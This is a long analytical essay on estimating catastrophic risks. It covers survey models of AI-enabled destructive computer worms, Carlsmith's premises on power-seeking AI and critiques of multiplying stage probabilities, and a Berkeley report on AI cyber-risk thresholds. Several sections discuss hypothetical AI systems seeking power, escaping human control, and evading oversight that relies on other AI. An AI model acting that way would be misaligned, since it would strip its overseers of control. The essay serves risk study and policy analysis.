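Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Willingness is the chance that at least one member of a class would release a destructive worm within a year if able to. Capability is the chance that members of the class are able to. If pᵢ is willingness times capability for class i, then

expected damage per year = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

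The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, because that worm could prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey. Of 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered in the summer of 2025, and 13 superforecasters and 4 experts answered a second round that winter. They read a 16-page version of the draft report that omitted the authors' probabilities, and did not discuss their answers with each other.

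The table multiplies the published median willingness by the published median capability for each class, without further improvements in AI. Hobbyists are missing because everyone put their capability at practically zero. (Halstead and Righetti's simulation draws from whole ranges, so its results will differ somewhat.)

| Attackers | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% × 0.008% = 0.007% | 85% × 0% = 0% | 99% × 0.035% = 0.03% |
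| Groups of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 4% × 2% = 0.08% | 60% × 0.05% = 0.03% | 90% × 12.5% = 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% × 33% = 1.3% | 57% × 15% = 8.5% | 18% × 67% = 12% |
| The most capable states | 3% × 95% = 2.9% | 35% × 92% = 32% | 5% × 94% = 4.7% |
| **Any attack in a year** | **4%** | **38%** | **26%** |

Halstead and Righetti report that the three groups' estimates of expected damage usually agree to within an order of magnitude. The estimates here barely do, because the experts put the chance of an attack at nine times the authors' figure.

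### The stage nobody else estimated

Halstead and Righetti chose the range for the damage from a single attack themselves instead of asking about it in the survey, because they thought it depended more on economics than on knowledge of hacking. They considered extending WannaCry's early growth by another 2 to 13 hours, which gives $6 billion to $3.9 trillion. They thought the top of that range was far too high, because defenders would react and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. They based their upper limit of $150 billion on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm does $85 billion to $193 billion of damage.

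The lower limit is less clear because its final value in the chapter on damage is $10 billion, but the description of the simulation gives $1 billion. If damage is lognormal, using the lower figure alone reduces the median from $39 billion to $12 billion.

Damage also contributes most of the uncertainty. Halstead and Righetti's intervals for willingness and capability imply that the top of the 90% interval for the yearly chance of an attack is only about 4 times the bottom. Damage's uncertainty share on the log scale is therefore about 78% if its range starts at $10 billion, and 92% if it starts at $1 billion. The top of the interval for expected damage would be about 20 times the bottom with the narrower range and 180 times with the wider one. They describe their final intervals as spanning one to two orders of magnitude, which fits the narrower range better.

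So the survey covered the stages that contribute least to the authors' uncertainty. Halstead and Righetti write that damage depends on how well modern defences would contain a worm, which is hard to judge without access to classified information. It is therefore doubtful that damage is mainly a question for economists.

### Asking for the total

A direct estimate of the total is a check on structural error, because respondents can allow for things that the modellers left out. Halstead and Righetti's formula, for example, ignores any help that AI gives to defenders. They also exclude worms that can rewrite themselves after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents make such worms possible.

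The rule for combining willingness and capability may be a bigger problem. Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class has the same ability, so a capability of 2% means a 2% chance that all the hackers in the class can carry out an attack and a 98% chance that none can. If ten hackers were willing to release a worm this year, the chance of an attack under this rule would be 2%. If each of the ten separately had a 2% chance of being able to, it would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Ability also varies within a class in the hypothetical test result, where 25% of hackers succeed. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate stage.

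The median direct estimates for 2026 were:

| Question | Respondents | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5-fold |
| Same | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3-fold |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5-fold |
| Same | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3-fold |

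The relative increases are similar, at roughly three to five times. In dollars, though, direct estimates of expected damage rise by $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters, compared with only $1 billion to $10 billion in the model. Halstead and Righetti consider even the direct baselines implausible, because destructive worms have done only about $11 billion of damage since 2009, or less than $1 billion a year.

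The authors get more moderate baselines by multiplying the direct probabilities in the first two rows by a damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion. The baselines are $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million a year for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). If these baselines rose in proportion to the probabilities, AI would add about $6 billion a year by the experts' figures and $2 billion by the superforecasters', in line with the model. But the results match partly because the authors chose the damage range for both calculations.

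Much of the gap between the model and the direct totals may come from comparing medians with means. The published model results are medians of a skewed distribution, while the direct figures for expected damage are means. Halstead and Righetti calculated each respondent's figure by multiplying each level of damage by the probability the respondent gave it, and respondents could then adjust the result. A lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of $1 billion to $150 billion has a median of $12 billion but a mean of $39 billion. Multiplying that mean by each group's chance of an attack in the first table gives $15 billion a year for the experts and $10 billion for the superforecasters, which exactly match their direct baselines.

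The match is closer than one would expect from such rough numbers, and a lower limit of $10 billion would give $21 billion and $14 billion. Still, it suggests that the high direct baselines follow from the respondents' own willingness and capability estimates, so they are not a sign of a missing stage. Anyone who finds these baselines implausible has reason to doubt those estimates too, or the damage range.

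In the direct estimates, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That adds $3 billion to $5.5 billion to expected damage, depending on which value represents the range, and could account for a third to a half of the superforecasters' baseline. There is almost no evidence about how likely such an event is.

### What the agreement is worth

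The similar relative increases show that respondents saw neither a large effect of AI that the model left out nor a reason why elite exploits would make little difference. They are weaker evidence that the increase would be three- to fivefold.

All four increases in the table come from the same small group, whose members had read the same draft. Removing the authors' probabilities from the draft avoided the most obvious kind of anchoring, but the text still presented elite exploits as the main obstacle to worm attacks. Some of the experts had also commented on earlier versions. If the draft exaggerated the obstacle, respondents would probably overestimate the effect of AI both in the parts and in the total. The authors' own figures are not independent either, because Halstead and Righetti moved their estimates towards the survey's where evidence on capability was ambiguous.

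Shared errors make two estimates agree whether or not they are right. Suppose each method has a 90% interval that extends a factor of 10 in either direction. If the errors were independent, the two results could easily differ by a factor of 20. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9 on the log scale, the results would usually differ by less than a factor of 3, but both could still be wrong by a factor of 10.

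Estimating the parts can also change a person's estimate of the total. In an experiment in *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, people who estimated the length of a crime as a whole tended to guess too low, while people who had first estimated its segments tended to guess too high. In the first round of the worm survey, the same people estimated both the parts and the total. A better test would randomly assign some respondents to estimate the parts and others to estimate the total, ideally with different background reading.

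### Errors that cancel

Two estimates can also agree on the total risk while disagreeing widely about its parts. Suppose the true chance that some criminal group is willing to release a worm is 50%, and the true chance that such groups are able to is 2%, so the yearly risk is 1%. An analyst who estimates 5% and 20% also gets 1%, though both values are wrong by a factor of ten. The errors stop cancelling when AI changes one of the stages. If AI raises capability to 40%, the true risk becomes 20%, but an analyst who uses the new capability figure and keeps willingness at 5% predicts 2%.

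Something similar happens with the survey's groups of about ten. The experts' median estimate is 15 times the authors' for willingness and a fortieth of the authors' for capability, so the products are fairly close, at 0.03% for the experts and 0.08% for the authors. If AI made every such group capable, the chance of an attack per year would be 4% on the authors' figures and 60% on the experts'.

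Disagreements also cancel out when the classes are combined. The experts and the superforecasters have similar totals, 38% and 26%, but the experts' total comes mostly from the most capable states and the superforecasters' from smaller states and groups of ten. The difference matters for policy because respondents thought that refusals and other safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Safeguards on a company's AI model will therefore achieve much less if the danger comes from leading states than if it comes from criminal gangs.

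The experts' medians imply a 32% yearly chance of an attack by one of the most capable states. Halstead and Righetti count one such attack, NotPetya, in the 26 years to 2023. At a constant 32% a year, the chance of seeing at most one attack in 26 years would be about 1 in 2,000. The experts may believe states have become more willing to launch one, but they would need a strong reason to expect such a large change.

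Medians from so few people are also fragile. In the second round, some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to build elite exploits, while others gave more than 50%. The median, 27%, may be a figure no expert believed. Running the model separately with each expert's answers, as SaferAI did for its cyberattack models, would be more informative.

### Estimating the parts or the whole

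Halstead and Righetti split the risk into stages partly because people may find a narrow question easier to answer than a broad one. Separate estimates also show where people disagree, and therefore what to study. The dispute over state willingness, for example, can't be seen in the totals alone. But Halstead and Righetti kept the model small because each extra stage adds modelling choices that are hard to scrutinise, and because the errors of different stages may be correlated.

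Experiments on simpler questions give decomposition some support. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that breaking a quantity into factors improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. Their experiments with 280 people also found an improvement for extreme and uncertain quantities. More recently, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reported that groups told to break a problem down made better estimates than groups told to combine their initial guesses.

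The yearly damage from worms is extreme and uncertain. However, researchers can score experiments on decomposition only if they know the true answers, and the components in those experiments are usually easier to picture than a foreign government's willingness to act. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplying components is especially sensitive to correlated errors, which are likely when all respondents have read the same draft.

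The same argument arose over SaferAI's models, when a critic suggested telling experts what an AI system can do and asking them for the yearly risk. Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that experts had told the team narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that they reached consensus on them more easily. The critic was not persuaded by the second point, arguing that if experts agree about every part but not the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combine the parts, and that asking only about the parts hides this disagreement.

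Krys answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different scenarios, and that narrow questions help separate misunderstandings from real disagreements. This is a fair point, but narrow questions do not guarantee a common interpretation or consensus. In Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of SaferAI's survey, two readings of one question about ransoms differed by a factor of more than three. In the worm survey, willingness estimates for every class of attacker ranged from close to zero to more than 60%.

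Krys conceded that the gain from easier questions might be lost when the model combines the answers, and that SaferAI had not compared the two methods. The team hopes to use direct estimates to find unrealistic parts of its models. The worm survey shows that this can work, since comparing the direct totals with the parts suggests that the estimates of state willingness are too high. But finding out which stage is wrong still requires estimates of the parts. Direct estimates are also a useful check only if the people giving them did not all learn about the problem from the modellers.

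### When the condition comes true

The published increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year applies only if AI meets the condition. To estimate the risk in a particular year, we also need the probability that AI will have met it by then. If meeting the condition adds $5 billion a year, a 5% chance that AI will have met it by 2027 means $250 million of expected extra damage from worms that year, and a 50% chance means $2.5 billion. The published intervals don't include this tenfold difference because they cover only the damage once the condition is met.

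In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. (These dates are from the summary of Halstead and Righetti's study, whose main text gives 2032 and 2030.) The second round of the survey covered only willingness and capability, so respondents did not update their dates.

AI then improved much faster than Halstead and Righetti had expected. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. For one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, produced 181 for the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now call both median forecasts conservative.

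They do not think AI has met the condition, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, and none of the exploits it had published met every part of their definition. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would meet it. The forecasts therefore look several years too late for the underlying capability, much like the experts' forecast for the virology test. The forecasts could still be less wrong about the condition itself if developers keep such models behind safeguards.

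An error in the predicted date can also make the damage estimate wrong. The survey asked about 2026, but attackers and defences will be different by the time AI meets the condition. Halstead and Righetti expect such AI models to raise the risk in the first weeks or months after release, while users are still installing patches. They are unsure about the longer term, because software makers can use the same AI to find flaws before they release a program. If the capability arrives years earlier than expected, more software will not have been checked this way, and the damage per attack could be higher than estimated.

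## Carlsmith's argument on power-seeking AI and its recalculations

Halstead and Righetti could compare their figures with two destructive worms, but there is no record of AI systems taking control from humanity, so an estimate of that risk depends almost entirely on the choice of stages and on judgement about each one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

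| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
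| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, would be enough to double the estimate.

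The first probability comes from forecasts of AI progress and the rest mostly from argument. On the fourth premise, for example, Carlsmith doubts that countries would coordinate to stop the less careful developers, given how countries have handled climate change. Carlsmith admits he has not thought much about the sixth premise.

Carlsmith got a range of about 1% to about 40% by putting low-end and then high-end values into every premise. As in the fraud example, multiplying extremes makes the range too wide if the errors are independent. Here they probably aren't, because someone who is too optimistic about the third premise is likely to be too optimistic about the fourth and fifth. Carlsmith notes that random sampling gives a narrower range but misses some of these correlations.

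Someone who now regards the first premise as certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. That correction may be too small, because one reason for giving the third premise a low probability was that researchers would have 50 years to make progress. If the systems arrive decades earlier, that reason is weaker, and the third premise's probability should rise too. Raising it from 40% to 60% would increase the product from 7.9% to 11.9%.

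To check whether the number of premises affected the estimate, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This version no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers more scenarios and should give a slightly higher figure than the six-premise version. It gives a slightly lower one, but the difference is too small to matter. The close agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises has little effect, because Carlsmith tried to make the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six premises.

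### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that long chains of premises produce low estimates almost automatically. In 2016 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Trump had passed four of them by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Two remaining stages at 50% would give him a 25% chance of the nomination, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

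The market prices also reflected months of news that Silver could not have known, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. He objects to Silver's estimates for the later stages, because anyone who imagines Trump winning the first four stages should also imagine him as a much stronger candidate at the fifth.

Yudkowsky describes three errors that usually lower the final estimate. People tend to choose middling probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. If six stages each have a true probability of 90%, the outcome has a 53% chance, but a cautious estimator who puts each stage at 75% gets 18%. With ten stages, the true probability is 35% and the cautious estimate is 6%, so a motivated sceptic can lower the estimate just by listing more stages.

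People also fail to condition on the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six stages has a 90% probability, and a 50% chance that it is easy to control, in which case each has 30%. The average for every stage is 60%, and six stages at 60% give 4.7%. The true probability is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%

The correct sequence of conditional probabilities is 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Each stage that goes badly is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next stage more likely to go badly. The error is the same as in the hospital example, except that the two groups are now possible worlds rather than real groups of skilled and clumsy hackers that the estimator could look at.

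The third error is omitting other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound for this reason. Developers might, for instance, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. If that premise is unnecessary and the other probabilities stay the same, the product rises to 6.4%. Some critics think the third premise is also unnecessary, because in a large world somebody will build a dangerous system even if safe ones are easy to make. Removing both premises gives 16%, but this is probably too high, since easy safety methods should also make the fourth and fifth premises less likely.

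Carlsmith warns readers about all three problems, but a warning doesn't guarantee a correct adjustment. Merging the premises into a single broad question, however, can hide how many things have to happen. Multiplying the conditional probabilities also gives the correct result if those probabilities are correct. Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the prospects for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) as an "egregious" example. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was already conditional, and he wanted to see how well the approach had worked elsewhere before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters used the approach all the time.

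### The opposite worry

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone. Someone who can easily picture each step of a takeover story may overestimate the probability of every step. If the six true probabilities average 45% and the estimates average 60%, the estimated product is 4.7% instead of 0.8%.

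Carlsmith worries that the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Carlsmith also discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it. Carlsmith tried to adjust the probabilities for both points but found it difficult.

An estimator can also make the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy by listing many separate routes to disaster and slightly overestimating the probability of each. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the total probability of disaster is 9.6%. If the estimator puts each at 5%, which does not seem alarmist, the total is 40%.

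### A survey of the same stages

A 2022 survey allows a rough comparison between the two methods of estimation. Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, conducted it for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The 42 respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 described themselves as experts to some degree. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest's question, which assumed that advanced AI had been invented and covered only AI that escapes human control. "Aligned" here means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend.

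| Stage | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are initially much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity has lost control | 57.0% | 75.9% |
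| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the stages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct estimate of the total** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The direct estimates are higher than the products by about a quarter for all respondents and a third for the experts. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, but it is small next to the fivefold errors in the examples above. It also doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. The same people gave both, so they may have tried to make their answers match.

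Froolow attributes almost all of the difference between the experts and the full group to the fifth stage, whether humanity could contain a misbehaving AI. But on the log scale, that stage accounts for about 62% of the difference in the products, and the third stage, on deliberate misuse, accounts for another 22%.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Froolow mainly argues that multiplying averages hides the disagreement among respondents. He borrows a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six stages, and multiplies the answers. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The headline estimate was 1.6%, about a tenth of the Future Fund's figure of 15%.

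Low products are common because no stage can exceed 100%, so a high value at one stage can't fully offset a low value at another. If four stages are at 60%, one is at 10%, and the sixth is at 100%, the product is still only about 1.3%.

However, the 1.6% depends on a particular kind of average. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

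so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The method averages the logarithms of the odds and then converts the result back to a probability. A two-stage example shows how it differs from the ordinary mean and the median. Suppose that each stage is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%.

| Average of the four products | Result |
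|---|---|
| Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% |
| Median | 9% |

The arithmetic mean equals the product of the stage means, 50% × 50%. This holds for any independent stages, however uncertain they are, so uncertainty alone does not lower the mean. It does lower the median, because three of the four combinations include at least one low value. The geometric mean of odds is also lower than the arithmetic mean, because the 1% product is much further from even odds than the 81% product when measured in log odds.

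The same is true of the survey. Froolow's 5,000 products had an arithmetic mean of 9.65% and a median of just under 3%. A commenter on the essay predicted that multiplying the arithmetic means of the six stages would give nearly the same mean without any simulation, and Froolow confirmed that it gave 9.74%. Missing answers explain the small difference.

Froolow calculated the 18.7% by taking the geometric mean of odds for each stage, where answers such as 99.9% pull the average up, and then multiplying the results. For the 1.6%, Froolow multiplied first and then took the geometric mean of odds, where tiny products pull the average down. In the two-stage example, the first order gives 25% and the second gives 12.5%. Froolow conceded to a commenter that changing the method partway was "a tiny bit naughty". Because the order changed, the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% overstates the effect of accounting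 for uncertainty.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the geometric mean of odds is the wrong average for this purpose. If the products describe worlds we might live in, then by the ordinary rules of probability, the overall probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean. In Froolow's own distribution, worlds with a risk of at least 50% have a 5% probability, so they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

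Froolow replied that there are good reasons to combine people's forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, and that it had outperformed the alternatives in two large comparisons. This defence is fair if the 42 people are each giving a noisy estimate of one probability. It doesn't fit the essay's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world, because that claim depends on reading the spread of their estimates as a range of possible worlds.

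A second objection is to mixing different people's answers. One commenter imagined an optimist who gives 10% for each of six stages and a pessimist who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each stage's answer at random from the two, nearly every product includes several of the optimist's values, and the mean falls to 2.6%. The two people probably disagree about something basic that affects every stage, and the mixed estimates represent nobody's view.

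Froolow checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The choice of average changes the result six- to eightfold, while the mixing changes it less than twofold. On a log scale, the choice of average accounts for about four fifths of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6%. Froolow considered the error from mixing tolerable for an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and pointed out that few of the correlations between stages were strong. This seems right about mixing, but it means the argument over the 1.6% is mostly about how to average.

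A few extreme answers also have a large effect. At a commenter's suggestion, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each stage, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Combining stages until only four remained hardly changed the mean.

Froolow's broader reply was that readers should look at the whole distribution instead of any average. Suppose a house-buyer hears that local houses have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then explains that the houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50% chance, while the rest have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house before choosing between rewiring it and buying cheap insurance. Similarly, Froolow wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is low or high, starting with whether people could contain a misaligned system.

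That advice may be sound, but the survey is a weak basis for it. The survey measures how much people disagree, not how the risk varies between possible worlds. One person could answer 50% because they think the outcome is down to chance. Another could answer 50% because they think alignment is either almost certain to work or almost certain to fail, but don't know which. Only the second person believes in two kinds of world, and Froolow could not distinguish the two people from their answers.

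### Letting the order of events vary

In a later essay, Froolow used the same survey to test the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe occurs only if all six premises hold. Froolow replaced this structure with a model of which happens first: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The simulation drew dates for the first two from the survey answers and recorded which event came first. It kept the stage probabilities fixed at their means.

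In this version, the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date for a solution to alignment was 2060, a few years after their median date for catastrophe, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come first, so a model that draws from the whole range of dates sometimes has it arrive in time.

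Part of the fall of about a third comes from runs in which another disaster happened before the AI one. The fall also depends on the strong assumption that researchers solve alignment in a single step and reduce the risk to zero. Froolow presents the result as a demonstration that model structure deserves more attention, and says the simpler model is better for some questions. For example, delaying the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in the simulation, but Froolow was not confident that the model was sophisticated enough to show the value of a one-year delay.

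The 9.8% and the 1.6% in Froolow's first essay are estimates for the same question, based on the same respondents, before any change to the structure. They differ mainly because one essay uses arithmetic means and the other uses the geometric mean of odds. This difference is much larger than the effect of adding the race.

### Layers of survival

Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turned this around in 2025 and asked what could prevent one. They describe four layers of protection:

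- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity
- people can reliably detect and disable AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability that all four fail is 6.25%.

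Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but disputes the 50% for the last layer. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, and that works only if alignment has succeeded. Suppose half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment. Once alignment has failed, those methods are useless, so oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%. The probability of destruction becomes

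0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This is one and a half times the original figure (Grossi describes the increase as roughly a third). If a third of the methods depend on alignment, a third on a research ban and a third on neither, only a third of the original 50% remains, and the result is 10.4%.

Grossi has found the same conditioning error that Yudkowsky described. The exact numbers are less convincing because they assume that every possibility is equally likely, and Grossi acknowledges that this assumption is controversial. It makes the result depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If only a quarter of the methods of oversight depended on alignment, the result would be 7.8%.

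The problem gets worse with Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios, which here means ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one more layer with a 50% chance of failing halves the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If the category contains four such layers, the figure is 0.4%. So a person who knows nothing about any layer could defend either 0.4% or 10.4%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible number for the total, only a number for each assumption about the unknown layers.

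A layer that fails can still affect the others. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an alarming accident leads governments to discourage AI research and cut its funding, but somebody eventually builds a powerful system anyway. Because research has slowed, people have only outdated methods for controlling it. The attempted ban has weakened oversight, an effect that is easy to miss in a model where each layer either succeeds or fails.

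Whether the conditions in the chain are necessary for destruction or for survival matters more than any of these refinements. With four conditions at 50% each, the chance of destruction is 6.25% in the first case and 93.75% in the second. Some critics of Carlsmith argue that catastrophe is the default and that many things must go right to avoid it. Uncertainty shares cannot settle that dispute, because calculating them requires assuming a structure for the chain.

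### When the argument itself may be wrong

The formula from Ord and colleagues for a possibly flawed argument gives a way to include such doubts in the estimate. Suppose that a risk model gives a probability of 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that the model is seriously wrong, and if it is, the risk is 5%. The total is then

0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%

About 85% of the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. If researchers studied the stages and found that the model's figure should be 0.05%, the total would fall only to 0.545%. If they instead halved the chance that the model is wrong, the total would fall to 0.345%.

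Estimating that chance is difficult, but Ord and colleagues make it easier by dividing the argument into theory, model and calculation:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A means that the argument is sound, T that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. In the example, a 99% chance for the theory, 92% for the model and 99% for the calculations would give a 90% chance that the argument is sound. For calculations there is some evidence from other fields. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, a sample of papers in two leading journals had flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found an error rate of about 88%. (Froolow published the spreadsheet behind the 1.6% so that others could check it.)

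For an argument like Carlsmith's, the doubt is mostly about M, for which no error rate is available. Allowing for that doubt could raise or lower the estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the six premises are the wrong structure. Carlsmith's original 5% becomes 9.5% if the risk in that case would be 20%, and 3.8% if it would be 1%. Ord and colleagues' warning that allowing for flaws tends to raise an estimate applies to very low figures, where the true value can hardly be lower. It is therefore more relevant to Froolow's 1.6% than to Carlsmith's 5%. A 10% chance of a wrong structure, with a risk of 20% in that case, would raise Froolow's figure to 3.4%, above the 3% that the Future Fund had named as a result that would change its plans.

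A second argument can reduce this uncertainty if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If two such arguments both gave 0.1% and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. If the risk were 5% when both were wrong, the total would be about 0.15%, compared with 0.59% for one argument alone. Froolow searched for published models of AI catastrophe with a probability for every step and found eleven sets of estimates. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten came from reviewers who had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's premises. If those premises are the wrong ones, all eleven estimates have the same flaw.

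## Berkeley's Bayesian network for AI-assisted phishing: when an error changes a decision

Carlsmith's 5% is not tied to any particular decision. AI companies, however, have to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards, and many have published thresholds for this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, compares the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and finds them hard to apply.

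Some of the wording is too vague to test. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a less skilled one, without specifying how much uplift would count. Many companies also compare what attackers can do with a new system to what they can do with existing AI, instead of to what they can do without AI. If each release raised the risk by 20%, and nobody considered 20% meaningful, five releases would raise the risk to about 2.5 times its original level without any of them crossing the threshold.

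Jackson and colleagues also object that companies treat thresholds as strict yes-or-no points. Test scores have a margin of error, so a system that can really solve 57% of a certain kind of task would reach a 60% cut-off on a 100-task test about three times in ten. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but releasing a system is a yes-or-no decision, so a company that switched to probabilities would still need a cut-off.

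### The phishing network

The report's proposal is to estimate risk with Bayesian networks. Each node in such a network is a quantity with a few possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the state of the first, and a conditional table lists those probabilities for every combination of states. (The attack steps in SaferAI's cyberattack models form a simple network of this kind.)

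The case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. The nodes include the AI's "linguistic mastery" and the company's email filtering, and the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. For each part of the problem, Jackson and colleagues suggest types of evidence and review published results:

| Part of the problem | Suggested evidence | A published result |
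|---|---|---|
| Targeting and personalisation | Capability tests, threat intelligence | 54% of people clicked on automated personalised emails, against 12% for ordinary phishing |
| Automated infrastructure | Tests of multi-step planning, black-market prices | 29 seconds on average to build a basic phishing page |
| Volume of attacks | Historical counts | 1.13 million attacks in a quarter of 2025, up from 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020 |
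| Countermeasures | Tests of filters, studies of staff training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails, with no false alarms |

These results come from real studies, but the network is only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues, who call their small networks "toy" models, do not estimate the actual risk from AI-assisted phishing or report a sensitivity analysis. They write that no standard method exists for converting test results into the probabilities a network needs.

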